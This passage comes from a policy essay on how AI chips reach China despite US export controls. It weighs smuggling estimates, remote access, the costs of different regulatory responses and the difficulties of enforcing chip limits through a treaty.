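The estimates agree, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method to estimate sales inside China. That method relies on thin evidence. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

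Epoch AI's other method starts from indictments and press investigations. Two cases, involving servers from Super Micro and chips bought by the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and the Megaspeed case is particularly uncertain. Grunewald reports that an Nvidia audit failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without its chips, the list's total would fall from about 282,000 H100 equivalents to 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

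Nanos and colleagues of SemiAnalysis use trade statistics instead. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of that gap may have an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers.

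Nanos and colleagues' price evidence is better. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more. If every unit were a $400,000 server with eight AI chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. These shouldn't be licensed H200s, because the January 2026 policy covers only exports from the United States.

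Trade statistics can't show which chip is in a server, prove that an exporter broke the law or show who uses the server now. They also leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nanos and colleagues call the public data "infallible", which is too strong. They also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but outsiders can't check that figure from the public statistics.

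Renting is the strongest evidence against the claim that smuggling replaced lawful circumvention. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and renting was generally legal until November 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance". Aarne and Petrie are right that the 2023 definition kept Nvidia from lawfully selling China a new chip that could replace the H100 for training. But companies continued to get around the controls lawfully, increasingly by changing where the chips were and who owned them.

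### What each response costs

Rule-writers have responded to gaming in several ways, each of which puts the cost on different people.

Fast revision puts much of the burden on companies, which must comply at short notice. BIS often issues interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. In 2023 BIS defended this practice, arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Commenters complained that the rule affected tens of millions of products and technologies, and that companies unsure of its meaning would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. BIS disagreed with the claim that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations.

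The November 2026 rule makes some revisions even faster by letting the commerce secretary add countries to the five that now need licences. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order, and banks have put related loans on hold. Some of those customers presumably had no connection with China.

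**Letters to individual companies**, such as the one that stopped H20 exports, are even quicker. But they make the rules less predictable, because a letter sets no general standard for other chip makers and officials can easily reverse it.

Tests based on a chip's purpose or marketing spare ordinary products, and makers of gaming cards can comply at little cost. But these tests are easy to exploit, and a test of actual use, like the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, costs more to enforce.

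With presumptions, the regulator doesn't have to predict the next design, but honest companies have to produce the evidence. 이 reports that the November changes have affected Samsung's foundry business as well as Korean packaging companies.

Broad limits with exemptions leave fewer gaps between categories, but they affect many parties that pose no threat. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, combined worldwide licensing with exceptions for trusted destinations and customers. Morrison Foerster writes that industry and US allies protested, and that after BIS abandoned enforcement in May 2025, companies didn't know which parts of the rule were still valid. That uncertainty lasted 18 months. BIS has since taken a narrower approach, requiring licences for five countries but exempting companies based in the United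 States if exporters meet reporting requirements.

Presumptions are probably the most effective measure against redesign for the effort involved, at least where a few foundries make all the relevant chips. They do little about smuggling, which is already illegal. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the effectiveness of H200 controls will depend less on their strictness than on enforcement inside China, where US influence is limited. One condition in the Federal Register relies on the chips' recipient to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

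### Why a treaty has fewer options

The United States can use all these responses because it writes, interprets and enforces its own export rule. Under a treaty between rivals, each state would also be subject to the other's judgement.

| Response | Difficulty under a treaty |
|---|---|
| Fast revision | A party that benefits from a gap can refuse to close it |
| Letters to companies | Neither state can give orders to the other's chip makers |
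| Tests of purpose | Each state would want to judge its own chips |
| Presumptions | The parties must agree on who decides whether a maker has rebutted one |
| Broad limits with exemptions | Each state would seek exemptions for its own industry and armed forces |

Aarne and Petrie distinguish fixed rules that bind everyone equally from discretionary enforcement, in which some party can restrict particular users or shut down their chips. Discretion helps against gaming because nobody can write a rule for every possible design, but it also gives whoever holds it power over their rivals.

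China could reasonably fear that the United States would use such power to help American companies. Under recent US rules, for example, BIS exempts US companies from the five-country requirement, and H200 exporters must show that sales to China won't take foundry capacity away from US customers. The United States could fear that Chinese officials would approve chips for their own military while objecting to every new American design. Each side might also suspect the other's hardware. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the licensing mechanism for another's chips, it could hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips unexpectedly.

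The parties could reduce these fears by agreeing on a formula for updating thresholds and limiting what officials may decide case by case, but that would again give chip designers a predictable target. A formula also wouldn't restrain a state that makes its own chips. As Aarne and Petrie point out, such a state could start producing chips that break the agreed threshold.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried that better algorithms will make any fixed limit obsolete. The same advances help whoever has the most computing power, so they think it is enough to govern the most advanced models as the frontier moves. This is reasonable if the danger comes from being at the frontier, but much weaker if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because more and more parties will eventually be able to reach that level while staying under the limit.

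One major advantage of a treaty over export controls is that China could agree to inspections. BIS has little power to search Chinese data centres for smuggled H100s, but treaty inspectors could count the chips there. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access, and they expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well too.

A treaty would be harder to revise but could give inspectors better access, so its drafters should start with a broad definition. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a registry costs little to run. If a party then designed a chip to fall just below the limit on use, it would still have to declare how many it owned.
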